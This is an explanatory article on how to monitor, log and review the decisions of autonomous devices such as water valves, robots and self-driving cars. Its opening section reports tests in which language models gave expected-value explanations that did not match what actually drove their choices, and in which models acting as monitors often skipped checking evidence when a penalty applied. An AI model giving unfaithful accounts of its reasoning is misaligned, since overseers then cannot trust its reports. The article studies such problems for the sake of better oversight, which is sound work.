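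If an undetected problem always causes a failure, inspecting saves an average of 15 points when the probability of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. An inspection costs 30 points, so a model that maximises its score should skip it at 10% and inspect at 70%. The models' explanations were mostly about expected value, yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points.

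Tafveez then took cases where a model had skipped the evidence and changed one factor at a time. Removing the cost of inspection reversed 91–100% of these decisions, depending on the model. Raising the probability to 70% reversed 9% of them for OpenAI's o3, 19% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. How the scenario presented the evidence could also change close decisions, but the explanations rarely mentioned it.

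A judge that read only the explanations would find careful reasoning about odds and miss much of what drove the decisions. Changing one factor and rerunning the decision is a better test, and it is practical for a device's software as long as someone has stored the original inputs.

The results also matter when a language model is the monitor. In 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected evidence when there was no penalty for doing so and nothing discouraged them. With a 60-point penalty, they inspected it in only 18–72% of cases. The scenarios were text and didn't involve physical devices, but the results suggest that designers should give a monitor essential readings automatically instead of letting it choose whether to request them.

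### An earlier proposal for watchdog agents

*Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) proposes combining several of these jobs in a separate "watchdog" program that stays with a device for life. The watchdog would interpret the device's surroundings, assess the risk of each action and block unacceptable ones. It would not need to find the best action, because a watchdog that could would make the device's own software unnecessary.

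The watchdog would always enforce hard limits, such as a car's maximum speed in a school zone. In an emergency, it could let the car break a soft limit, such as a limit on sharp cornering meant to keep passengers comfortable.

In the more original part of the proposal, the watchdog would keep testing the device during use. It would disconnect the software's output from the motors, feed the software invented situations and observe what the device would have done. The idea comes from behavioural tests in which researchers expose dogs to standard situations and compare their reactions. Several watchdogs would divide up the possible situations, and a "shepherd" program would direct their search. After the device learned something new, the watchdogs would look for actions that had become unacceptable.

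The watchdog would not use the device's internal features, because manufacturers often keep their software secret. It would therefore be more widely applicable than SAFE, but would lack the information that made SAFE work. The same input can produce different actions depending on what the device has stored in memory, so passing an invented test does not guarantee the same behaviour later.

The proposal includes no experiments, and Abbass and colleagues list several unsolved problems. A watchdog would need time to learn about a new device and might have to restrict it severely in the meantime. It could approve a long series of individually harmless actions that together cause harm. A human supervisor could help, but might be too slow.

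### When unsound decisions are rare

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if unsound decisions are rare. Suppose a device makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are unsound, and the monitor catches 90% of the unsound decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It then flags 9 unsound decisions and about 100 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsound** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
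| **Sound** | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| **Total** | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are correct. Reducing false alarms would raise this share much more than catching the one unsound decision the monitor misses. If the monitor caught all 10 unsound decisions, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 9 but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound decisions, the share would be about 47%.

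Laboratory results can hide this problem because researchers often test on similar numbers of successes and failures. Suppose a detector catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 24% of successes. In a test with equal numbers of each, 76% of its alarms are right. Among the 10,000 decisions above, it would raise about 2,400 alarms, and fewer than eight would be right.

If the better monitor blocks every decision it flags, it interrupts about 11 sound decisions for each unsound one it stops. Automatic blocking is therefore worthwhile only if an unsound decision does more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless interruption. That may be true of a car that can safely wait a few seconds behind a school bus. It is less likely when the interruption is itself dangerous, as it sometimes was in the simulated insulin tests. A milder response, such as slowing down or asking a person, makes false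 alarms less harmful, so it is reasonable to act on weaker signs.

The same monitor is much more useful for a review queue. At five minutes per case, reviewing all 10,000 decisions would take 833 hours, while reviewing the 109 flagged ones would take about nine. Reviewers would find an unsound decision in about one flagged case in 12, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample. But they would not see the one unsound decision that the monitor missed. To have an even chance of finding it by random sampling, they would need to review about half of the 9,891 unflagged decisions.

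A second monitor could shorten the queue. If it confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 18 cases would remain, eight of them unsound. This assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. If both rely on the same camera, a misleading scene may cause errors in both.

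## Finding out what a decision caused

After picking a decision from the queue, reviewers usually want to know what it caused. Suppose the household water valve receives a command to close. Its motor could jam and leave the valve open, the valve could close while water kept running from a tank in the attic, or it could close and cut off the water when there was no leak. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the device carried out the command, whether its surroundings changed as intended, and whether another choice would have changed the result. Position switches and flow meters can show what the valve and the water did. No sensor can measure what would have happened otherwise, so reviewers have to estimate it using a model, a comparison or an experiment.

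### Checking commands and their effects

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a software agent that would defend the computers on a military vehicle or aircraft. After the agent launches an action, its execution monitoring gives it a status such as "done", "not done" or "wrongly done". Its effects monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings and rates them as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Any status except "done", or any unsatisfactory change, triggers a function that compares the plan with its execution and effects. That function can change how the agent carries out the action or request a new plan.

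For the water valve, "done" would mean that the position switch shows the valve shut, and a satisfactory effect would mean that the flow has stopped. The distinction matters because a jammed valve needs repair, while water that keeps running after the valve has shut suggests a second source.

When the agent launches a plan, it also specifies what its sensors should watch for. If the device stores these expectations beforehand, they also help reviewers, because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Kott and colleagues left updating a plan during its execution to later research.

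A device's own report is weak evidence that anything happened. *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) mentions a window shade that acknowledged commands while stuck, and a radiator valve that heated constantly because of a blocked pin without detecting the fault. Their system, Peeves, checks such reports against other sensors nearby.

They tested it for two weeks in an office that four people were using. The office had 48 sensors, which covered 2,773 events of 22 types, such as a door closing or a fan starting. For each type of event and each sensor, Peeves searches for the time window in which the readings best reveal the event. When the door closes, for example, the light changes mostly beforehand, while the vibration comes in the four seconds afterwards. Peeves subtracts the average reading from just before the window, so that slow changes such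 as the weather matter less. It then calculates simple features, such as the highest reading and the average, and scores each one:

Score = (H(event) − H(event | feature)) / H(event)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(event) is the uncertainty about whether the event happened, and H(event | feature) is the uncertainty that remains once the feature is known. A feature that always reveals the event scores 100%, and one that reveals nothing about it scores 0%. Peeves keeps features that score above 40% and trains a classifier on them.

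The classifier made no errors for nine of the 22 event types. For 15 types, it caught more than 99.9% of false reports made at random moments without rejecting any real events. Some of these results are based on few events, though. The coffee machine ran only 20 times in the test data, so the true rate at which Peeves rejects real uses could be as high as 14%.

Peeves also has to learn from a period when the devices report accurately. It checks only reported events, so it would miss a door that opened without a report. *Haunted house*, a follow-up article using the same kind of office data, extends the method to unreported events.

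Checking physical effects can also keep a device from drawing the wrong conclusion from a failure. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a robot hand that stopped short of a bowl and closed on air. Its control software then treated the bowl as impossible to grasp. When the software had a log showing that the hand had come down against a surface, it tried again from a clear direction and succeeded. Adding a log of what each action did and where the objects ended up raised the system's score on a set of robot tasks from 70.1% to 80.8%.

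### The result under another choice

The effect of a decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under a stated alternative:

Effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)

Y(a) is the result of the action the device took, and Y(a′) is the result of the alternative in the same circumstances, both observed and unobserved. How good the action looks depends on which alternative it is compared with. Closing the valve at once may look good compared with leaving it open all night, but poor compared with reading the moisture sensor first.

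Since the device takes only one action, the result of the other is never observed. The average effect of many decisions is easier to estimate than the effect of a single one. Suppose a robot can pick up glasses with either of two grips, and it drops 10 glasses in 100 with each. It might drop the same 10 with both grips because those glasses are slippery, in which case changing the grip would not have saved any of them. Or it might drop a different 10 with each grip, in which case changing the grip would have saved every glass that broke. The robot's logs would look identical in both cases, because it never picks up the same glass in the same circumstances with both grips.

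*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on such logs cannot resolve this, however much data it has. It can make progress if the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces. The example is a boat that an unseen current pushes off course. A model that has learned the average effect of each heading can then estimate where the boat would have gone on another heading:

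Estimated result of a′ = observed result + predicted result of a′ − predicted result of a

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will end up 10 metres east on the heading it took and 4 metres east on another. The boat ends up 13 metres east, so the current seems to have added 3 metres. On the other heading, it would have ended up about 4 + 3 = 7 metres east.

In four simulated systems, the model explained 38–46% of the variation in true counterfactual results without this correction and 86–96% with it. The correction works over short periods, before the current and the heading have affected each other much. It fails when the disturbance changes how strongly the command acts, as when a worn motor delivers only part of the requested force. It can also fail when objects suddenly come into contact.

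### Replaying decisions to find costly ones

An engineer can use a simulator to rerun a stored situation with a different action. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, used this method to find the prediction errors that had mattered to how a self-driving car drove. Wrongly predicting that a distant vehicle will change lanes is harmless if the car would have driven the same way without that prediction, but wrongly predicting that a stopped truck will move off may cause a crash.

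Their measure is regret, the gap between the best action in hindsight and the action taken:

Regret = max R(a) − R(â)

Here â is the action taken, a ranges over the available actions, and R is the reward, which falls with collisions and rises with progress along the road. The calculation uses what the other drivers actually did instead of what the car had predicted.

Rewards in different situations are hard to compare. In one simulated scene, the car hit the stopped truck, and in another it swerved sharply to avoid traffic. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, so the crash looked slightly less serious. Nakamura and colleagues therefore converted rewards into probabilities:

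P(a) = exp(R(a)) / Σ exp(R(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The new regret is the highest probability minus the probability of the action taken, which gave 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

The conversion lowers the regret for a bad action when there are more good alternatives, even though the mistake is hardly any smaller. If one good action has a reward of 0 and the car takes an action with a reward of −5, the regret is about 0.99. If there are ten equally good actions and the car takes the same bad one, the regret is only about 0.10, because the ten share the probability.

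The researchers applied the measure to 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each. The 20 scenes with the highest regret overlapped by only 35% with the 20 with the largest prediction errors. They then retrained the predictor on different sets of scenes and tested it on three other high-regret scenes. The table shows the average cost of collisions.

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost |
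|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

Choosing scenes by regret clearly worked better than choosing them at random, but the test used only three scenes. The collision cost was about three times as high as with retraining on everything, although Nakamura and colleagues call the result competitive.

A sound decision can have high regret because the calculation uses what other drivers did afterwards. A reviewer who treats high regret as proof of an unsound decision therefore introduces outcome bias. The calculation also assumes that other drivers would have moved the same way if the car had acted differently, although some might have reacted.

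Later work tries to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that observes what happens when a robot pushes blocks, infers hidden properties such as their weight and friction, and reruns the scene with other actions. If the push failed to separate two blocks, the system searches for a push that would have separated them. If it finds none, and the inferred weight and friction are right, the choice of push did not cause the failure.

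### Comparison with a reference driver

A reviewer can compare a decision with what a competent decision-maker would have done, rather than with the best possible action. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a study by Waymo researchers, compared the company's software with a model of a sober human looking at the danger. The researchers simulated fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, with the software replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 of these simulations, the software ended up in a conflict that required urgent braking or steering.

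The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model human prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. The cases also all come from human drivers' crashes, so they leave out any dangerous situations that only self-driving cars get into.

The model is a demanding benchmark because it assumes constant attention, which no real driver maintains. But it is lenient in another respect, because Scanlon and colleagues gave the model human the same speed and position as the Waymo car at the start of each conflict. The study therefore compares how well each one brakes and steers, but does not test whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly.

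After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate presumably takes the car's speed of 17 mph as given. According to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026), the car was probably exceeding a 15 mph school-zone limit moments earlier. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting her, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is 225, a car that started at 15 mph and braked equally hard over that distance would have stopped before reaching her.

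This is rough arithmetic, and a slower car would also have been somewhere else when she ran out. But it shows that the answer depends on which alternative is used for comparison. The car did well compared with a human driving at the same speed, but it may have caused an avoidable injury compared with its own software driving more slowly. The Robot Report added that Waymo's figure was hard to verify because the company had not released a video.

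Someone must also decide how good the reference driver should be. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by changing the model's response time, which is similar to choosing a quicker percentile of human drivers. A proposed United Nations regulation would forbid self-driving systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes defining "preventable" by simulating a skilled and attentive driver, but leaves it to future work to determine whether its driver model is appropriate.

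Crash rates avoid the problem of the inherited speed because they reflect how fast a car approaches as well as how it brakes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road safety institute, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. However, the human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, and crash rates can't show whether any particular decision caused a crash.

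### When the action removes the evidence

When a smart water valve closes after a leak alarm, it can erase the evidence of whether closing was right. The flow stops whether the cause was a burst pipe or a forgotten tap, and a small leak may leave no visible trace. If the valve closes at every alarm, its maker may never learn how many alarms were real.

The maker can recover this information by having the valve sometimes wait before closing. Suppose the valve has 1,000 low-risk alarms, and in a randomly chosen 10% of them it waits ten minutes while its sensors keep measuring. If 3 of the 100 delayed alarms turn out to be leaks, there were probably about 30 leaks among the 1,000.

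This is a simple case of reweighting, which estimates from logged decisions how a different policy would have done:

V = (1/n) Σ yᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

For each of the n decisions, xᵢ is the information the device had, aᵢ is the action it took and yᵢ is the result. The device took that action with probability p, and the policy under evaluation would have taken it with probability π. To estimate the results of always waiting, the maker sets π to 1 for waiting and 0 for closing at once. The device waited with probability 0.1, so each delayed alarm has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the others have a weight of zero. Three of the delayed alarms were leaks, so with y = 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, V = (3 × 10)/1,000, or 3%.

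With only three leaks to go on, the true number among the 1,000 alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 85, so the maker can't yet tell whether leaks are more common than the 2% at which closing becomes worthwhile. If the true rate is 3%, the maker would need about 11 times as many alarms to be reasonably sure.

The formula works only if the device sometimes takes every option the new policy would take. Yang and colleagues point out that a device that always makes the same choice supplies no evidence about the alternatives. If the valve always closes when the floor is wet, for example, the log contains no cases in which it waited. Rarely chosen options are also a problem, because a single case of an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a weight of 1,000.

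The log must also include whatever influenced the choice. Suppose owners sometimes close the valve by hand because they hear dripping, but the log does not record the sound. Closures would then tend to coincide with leaks, so waiting would look safer than it is. Choosing at random prevents this, because the choice does not depend on whether the pipe is leaking.

Medicine has the same problem whenever a prediction leads to treatment. Suppose a hospital monitor warns that 100 patients may deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate, but doctors treat all 100 and only 10 do. In the records, the monitor appears to have been right about 10 patients, although it was right about 40. If engineers retrain it on these records, it may rate such patients as safe and stop warning about them. Similarly, in the 1990s, software trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma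 as lower-risk than others. Doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors withhold treatment from patients because the software predicts they will die, the deaths will seem to confirm that the software is accurate.

Random trials would separate the prediction from the treatment, but they are acceptable only when neither option is clearly worse, a condition doctors call equipoise. The valve comes closest to this near the 2% break-even point, where closing and waiting cost about the same on average and better information is most likely to change the policy. Even there, particular people bear the costs of the trial. If a ten-minute delay adds 100 euros of damage to each leak, it adds 300 euros across the three leaks, some of which may fall on a neighbour who never agreed to take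 part.

Some experiments are too dangerous to run, such as letting a car pass 10% of stopped school buses to see what happens. For decisions like this, reviewers have to rely on replay and comparison, and accept that the answer depends on the simulator.

### Late, scattered and joint effects

The longer an effect takes to appear, the harder it is to link to one decision. Birnbach and colleagues found that opening a fridge increased its power use only after a delay, because the fridge first had to warm up. Searching a longer time window catches slower effects but also includes more unrelated events. The researchers randomised when automatic events started, such as a camera switching on, so that events wouldn't regularly overlap. Over months or years, an earlier condition can also cause both the decision and the result. For example, heart patients who die after a needless shock from an implanted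 defibrillator may already have been sicker than other patients.

Effects can be spread over so many devices that no single decision seems to matter. If 100,000 thermostats each switch on a one-kilowatt heater at six o'clock, they add 100 megawatts to the load on the electricity grid. Delaying one heater would make no noticeable difference, so a reviewer who judges each thermostat separately will find no harm. A useful review compares whole policies, such as starting all the heaters at six or spreading the starts over an hour.

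Some results happen only when two decisions combine. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on a remote assistant's wrong answer. The car would presumably have kept waiting if the answer had been correct, or if a rule had barred it from passing a bus on the assistant's word alone. Since both the wrong answer and the lack of such a rule made a difference, a reviewer can't use one to excuse the other.

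In other cases, either of two decisions would have caused the failure by itself. Suppose a water heater and a car charger switch on together, and each alone would overload the circuit. The power would still have failed if only the heater or only the charger had stayed off, so changing one decision at a time suggests that neither caused the failure. An engineer has to simulate every combination of decisions, which means 2ⁿ runs for n devices, or about a million for 20.

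One way to divide the effect between the devices is to average what each one adds across every order in which they could have switched on. This average, called the Shapley value, assigns half of the power failure to the heater and half to the charger. It doesn't show which of them, if either, decided badly.

### Harm compared with the alternative

Plain harm is a bad result, such as an injury or a flood. Counterfactual harm is the amount by which a decision left someone worse off than an alternative would have. The child in Santa Monica suffered plain harm. If Waymo's estimate is right, she suffered no counterfactual harm compared with an attentive human driving at the same speed, but she may have suffered some compared with a car approaching more slowly.

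The concept also helps identify harm that may not show up in an average. The robot will drop 10 glasses in 100 with either grip. If changing grips makes it drop a different 10, the change saves 10 glasses and breaks 10 that would have survived. The owners of those broken glasses have grounds for complaint even though the average is unchanged. Yang and colleagues design their robot to reject a change of plan when the estimated probability of this kind of harm is too high.

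The logs look the same in both cases, so that estimate depends on the assumptions of the robot's model. But the logs still put an upper limit of 10% on the probability of harm here, whatever the model assumes, because a change of grip can't break more glasses than the new grip drops. If the new grip dropped only one glass in 100, the probability would be at most 1%.

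## What to record about a decision, and who examines the record

Estimating what a decision caused requires a record of what information the device had and what it did at the time. A practical approach is to identify the questions a reviewer will need to answer and store the data those answers require. This is a compromise between storing everything the device senses, which is expensive and intrusive, and storing only its actions, which leaves the reviewer to guess what information it had.

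| Reviewer's question | What the device has to store |
|---|---|
| What did it sense? | Readings and their times, plus any sensor that was faulty or that it left unread |
| What did it believe? | Its estimates, with probabilities |
| What could it have done? | The options it compared, and any that a limit ruled out |
| Why did it choose as it did? | The goals, weights or rule behind the choice |
| Which software made the choice? | Versions of the program, the learned model and the settings |
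| What followed? | The effect it expected, and later readings |

For example, the household water valve that closed because of a 10% leak probability might store this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Device and time | Valve 0417, 3 March, 19:42:10 |
| Software | Program 5.1, leak model 2.3 |
| Settings | Missed leak costs 2,000 euros; needless closure costs 40 euros; never close while sprinklers run |
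| Readings | Flow of 9 litres a minute for 14 minutes; sprinklers off; floor sensor working but not read |
| Belief | Leak probability 10% |
| Options | Stay open, expected cost 200 euros; close, expected cost 36 euros |
| Choice and reason | Close; lower expected cost, no limit broken |
| Expected effect | Flow stops within 10 seconds |
| What followed | Valve shut at 19:42:14; flow zero at 19:42:15; owner reopened it at 19:50 and reported a running tap |

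A reviewer can check the arithmetic and confirm that closing was the cheaper of the two options. The record also reveals a flaw: the valve skipped an easy and useful check of its floor sensor. A log of only the readings the valve used would not have included this flaw. The maker should store the last entry separately so that it can withhold the outcome from reviewers at first.

Recording the software version is useful only if the maker keeps a working copy of every version. An engineer can then feed the stored readings to the same software, confirm that it makes the same choice, and change one reading at a time to see which ones affected the choice. If the software uses random numbers, the record also needs the number that started the sequence. A device that keeps learning after sale has its own version of the software, so it has to save copies of what it has learned.

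### The ethical black box

In the best-known proposal for such a record, *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They thought that investigators would need the recorder to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one.

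*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) made the stronger claim that if the recorder stored each step of a robot's ethical reasoning, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot had decided wrongly. This is plausible for a robot that works through explicit rules. But if a robot chooses its actions with a neural network, its internal states are long lists of numbers, which do not by themselves explain a decision.

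A draft standard followed five years later. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, specify one record that describes the robot and names a person responsible for it, another that keeps count of the stored data, and a long series of records from the robot's operation. Each operational record must have a date, the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's, and a checksum for detecting errors. The rest is optional:

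- battery level and wireless connection
- the movement that the robot ordered from each motor, and the movement it got
- readings from touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors
- sound clips and camera images
- the user's commands and the robot's replies
- a numerical code for the robot's decision, with a written reason if there is one

In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05 and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. The robot turns left, and the stored reason is "obstacle detected". That explains why it did not continue straight, but not why it turned instead of stopping. The draft has no dedicated fields for the alternatives, how certain the robot was, or the version of the decision software, although a maker could put all of these in a field reserved for its own use.

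By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, in which time a robot moving at half a metre per second travels a metre. It might store a camera image every ten seconds. Each image in the draft's example takes up 307,200 bytes, or about 2.7 GB a day, so a 16 GB memory card would hold about six days of images. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest, so if someone reported harm two weeks later, the images would be gone.

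Winfield (2022) called version 0.1 of *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* incomplete and said that other versions would follow. The draft came from RoboTIPS, a research project based in Bristol and Oxford. The project's list of papers, *publications and useful links*, runs to 2025 but includes neither a later draft nor the separate standards for self-driving cars, healthcare robots and toys that *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) envisaged.

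### Three staged accidents

The RoboTIPS team built recorders for several robots, including the small e-puck and the MIRO, and tested the idea on staged accidents. In April 2022, volunteers acted out the collapse of an elderly man who lived with Pepper, a care robot. Pepper should have called for help when he stopped moving, but apparently had not, and a paramedic found the robot wandering around the kitchen. Two investigators inspected the scene, studied the recorder's data and interviewed five people, whose accounts were not always reliable. According to Winfield, the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. He withheld the details because the team planned to repeat the exercise with new volunteers. RoboTIPS (2025) reported on its website that the team did this in July, again with a correct result.

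The June 2023 case concerned a girl's unhealthy attachment to a robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, partly for ethical reasons, and the investigators found the cause of the misbehaviour.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a case. "Paul", a warehouse worker, wore powered arm supports that helped him lift boxes. He scuffled with his supervisor, "Mike", who fell and later accused Paul of pushing him with the machine's added strength. Paul then went back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face. He said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from shielding himself.

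The recorder stored 12 values a second, six from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six from the elbow joints. All the values dropped to zero when the box fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. The team had disconnected it on purpose. The investigators recommended a fail-safe so that a power cut could not freeze the arms under load.

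The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike in the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he had not. But a real fault that day had kept the recorder from storing the muscle readings, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion.

Even the evidence of the power cut was ambiguous, because a broken recorder could also have produced nothing but zeros. The investigators suggested adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot was on and working. They found the muscle and control data hard to understand, and wanted an exoskeleton expert and a tool for replaying the log. In hindsight, they would have read the log before interviewing anyone so that they could ask better questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

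These exercises suggest that a recorder is useful, but they don't show how much it adds, because no second team investigated the same accidents without one. The known causes were a power cut and a virus, and finding these is different from judging whether a working robot chose well. RoboTIPS's *project information* rightly describes the recorder as part of an investigation and not as the "answer" to what went wrong.

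### Following a chain of devices

In many homes, one device triggers another, so a device's own record may not explain what it did. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the logs of commercial smart-home systems and found them insufficient for diagnosing attacks. A log might show that a camera detected motion at 11:13 and a light came on at 11:14, but not whether the motion triggered the light.

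Their system, ProvThings, stores these links. They built it for Samsung's SmartThings, a smart-home platform where apps and a software stand-in for each device run on Samsung's servers. ProvThings adds code to these programs to report where data came from and which event led to which command, then joins the reports into a graph. To save time and storage, it analyses each program beforehand and adds the code only where an instruction can affect security, for example by unlocking a door.

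An investigator can follow the graph backwards from a result or forwards from a cause. In one example, a woman comes home to find her front door open and her belongings stolen. An investigator can trace the unlock command back through the graph to an app she had installed to lock the door when she left. Weeks earlier, the app had fetched the command "unlock" from an attacker's website and kept it for a day when the house was empty.

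The same method can help distinguish a faulty part from a bad instruction. If a kitchen light keeps turning off and the graph contains matching "off" commands, the cause is an app or its settings. If the graph contains none, the light is probably broken.

Wang and colleagues tested ProvThings on 26 attacks. Two of the researchers worked out by hand what each graph should contain, and ProvThings reproduced all 26 graphs in full. But the researchers had written the attack apps themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how ProvThings handles kinds of attack they did not think of. The table shows how much longer the system took to respond to events with ProvThings running.

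| Test | Selective reporting | Reporting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 236 apps in a simulator, average | 20.6% | 40.4% |
| Siren that sounds when a gun case moves | 5.3% | 13.8% |
| Text message about high power use | 4.5% | 8.7% |

The abstract's figure of "just 5%" for delay comes from the two tests with physical devices. The average delay in the simulator was four times as large in relative terms, but only about 75 milliseconds. A busy household with 500 events a day would need about 260 KB of storage a day.

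ProvThings works only if attackers have not taken control of the devices or of Samsung's servers. Its graph shows which rule led to an action, but not whether the rule was sensible. If a learned model made the decision, the graph could show which data went in and which command came out, but not why the model produced that command.

In *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), Norval, Cobbe and Singh argue that technical logs are not enough, because people in several organisations also make decisions that affect what a device does. They call for "reviewable" systems, whose operators keep records of design choices, contracts and working procedures alongside the logs. Those records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use them.

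They illustrate this with an invented accident in a smart city, where a networked car hits a pedestrian at a red light. The car's vision software missed both the pedestrian and the light. Its maker had left drivers to install updates, nobody had updated this car for seven months, and the old version worked poorly in low light. The street was dark because the lighting company relied on a mapping service that wrongly reported the street empty. The ambulance was late because its dispatcher used the same incorrect map, and because staff had not entered a nearby sports event into the planning system.

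No device's own record would have revealed all of this, and one cause was a task that staff had skipped. The example is optimistic, though, because the companies kept extensive logs and answered the investigator's questions.

### Can a reviewer reconstruct the decision?

In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) tries to measure how complete a decision record is. His software, TRACE, links each object a robot detects to the sensor readings behind it, and stores what the robot infers from those objects. It then stores the chosen action, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it. Finally, it compares the intended movement with the actual one.

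Evidence traceability is the share of the factors in a decision that have a documented link to a sensor reading. If three factors out of four have one, the score is 75%. Temporal continuity measures gaps in the log:

Temporal continuity = 1 − (total length of gaps / length of the period)

With gaps of 20 and 16 seconds in an hour, the score is 1 − 36/3,600, or 99%. A record can score this high and still lack the data from an accident that happened during one of the gaps.

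Reconstructability is a stricter measure. A decision scores 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason, and 0 if any is missing. The overall score is the share of decisions that score 1.

Temel simulated 500 decisions by a warehouse robot in five situations, such as a worker stepping too close. He reports 98.6% for traceability, 99.0% for continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability. The last figure is doubtful, because he also states that 23 of the 500 decisions could not be fully reconstructed, which would make it 95.4%. He had set the simulation to cut the reason short in 2% of cases and to run out of time to store the conditions in 2.5%, which would give a figure close to 95.4%, so the test mostly reproduced his assumptions. Temel did not run the other methods he compared with TRACE, but estimated their scores from their designs.

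A more basic problem is that a complete log can describe a bad decision. Suppose a self-driving car records that a remote assistant reported no active signals on a school bus, that the car considered waiting, and that it drove on because the road was clear. The decision scores 1 because the log contains an action, an alternative and a reason, even though the car passed the school bus illegally. The measures show only whether a reviewer has something to judge. Temel also acknowledges that he has not tested whether investigators would find the reconstructions useful.

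Reasons composed after a decision are weaker evidence. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model around a single output to estimate which inputs mattered most. This estimate can help an engineer but does not show which alternatives the device evaluated. A written explanation can be worse, because software can compose a plausible reason for almost any action. Storing the reason at the time of the decision prevents later rewriting, but Tafveez's tests of language models showed that this does not prove the reason was the real cause.

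TRACE's stored conditions are more useful here because an engineer can test them. In one simulated case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away and recorded that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. The engineer can rerun the decision with the worker at 2.1 metres. If the robot still stops, the stored condition is wrong or incomplete.

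### Tampering, privacy and storage

The people who keep a record may have reasons to change it. As Norval and colleagues point out, a company's logs can become evidence against it. The checksum in the draft standard for the ethical black box gives little protection. It is a short code calculated from the contents of a record, so it reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the record can calculate a new one. A stronger design uses a cryptographic hash, a code for which it is practically impossible to find different contents that match. Each code also covers the one before it:

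hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If each record's code is calculated from that record and the previous code, changing the 50th record changes its code and every later one. A maker with full access could still recalculate the whole chain. But if the device regularly sends its latest code to an outsider, such as an insurer, the recalculated chain will not match the codes the outsider holds. These checks protect a record only after the device has written it, so a faulty sensor or a program designed to deceive can still produce false records with valid codes.

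Norval and colleagues note that logging is also a form of surveillance. A water valve's flow readings reveal when people shower and when they are on holiday, and the ethical black box may store sounds and images from inside a home. The fictional carmaker in the smart-city example has a reasonable compromise. Its cars send the company reports on whether their systems work, but keep camera images and movement records on board until an investigator needs them. However, a fire or a determined owner could destroy the only copy.

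Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second would produce between 1.7 and 4.2 GB of full records a day, at least 6,500 times as much as ProvThings stores for a busy home. Six months of records from 100,000 robots would take up more than 30 petabytes. He expects compression could reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but has not tested it at that scale.

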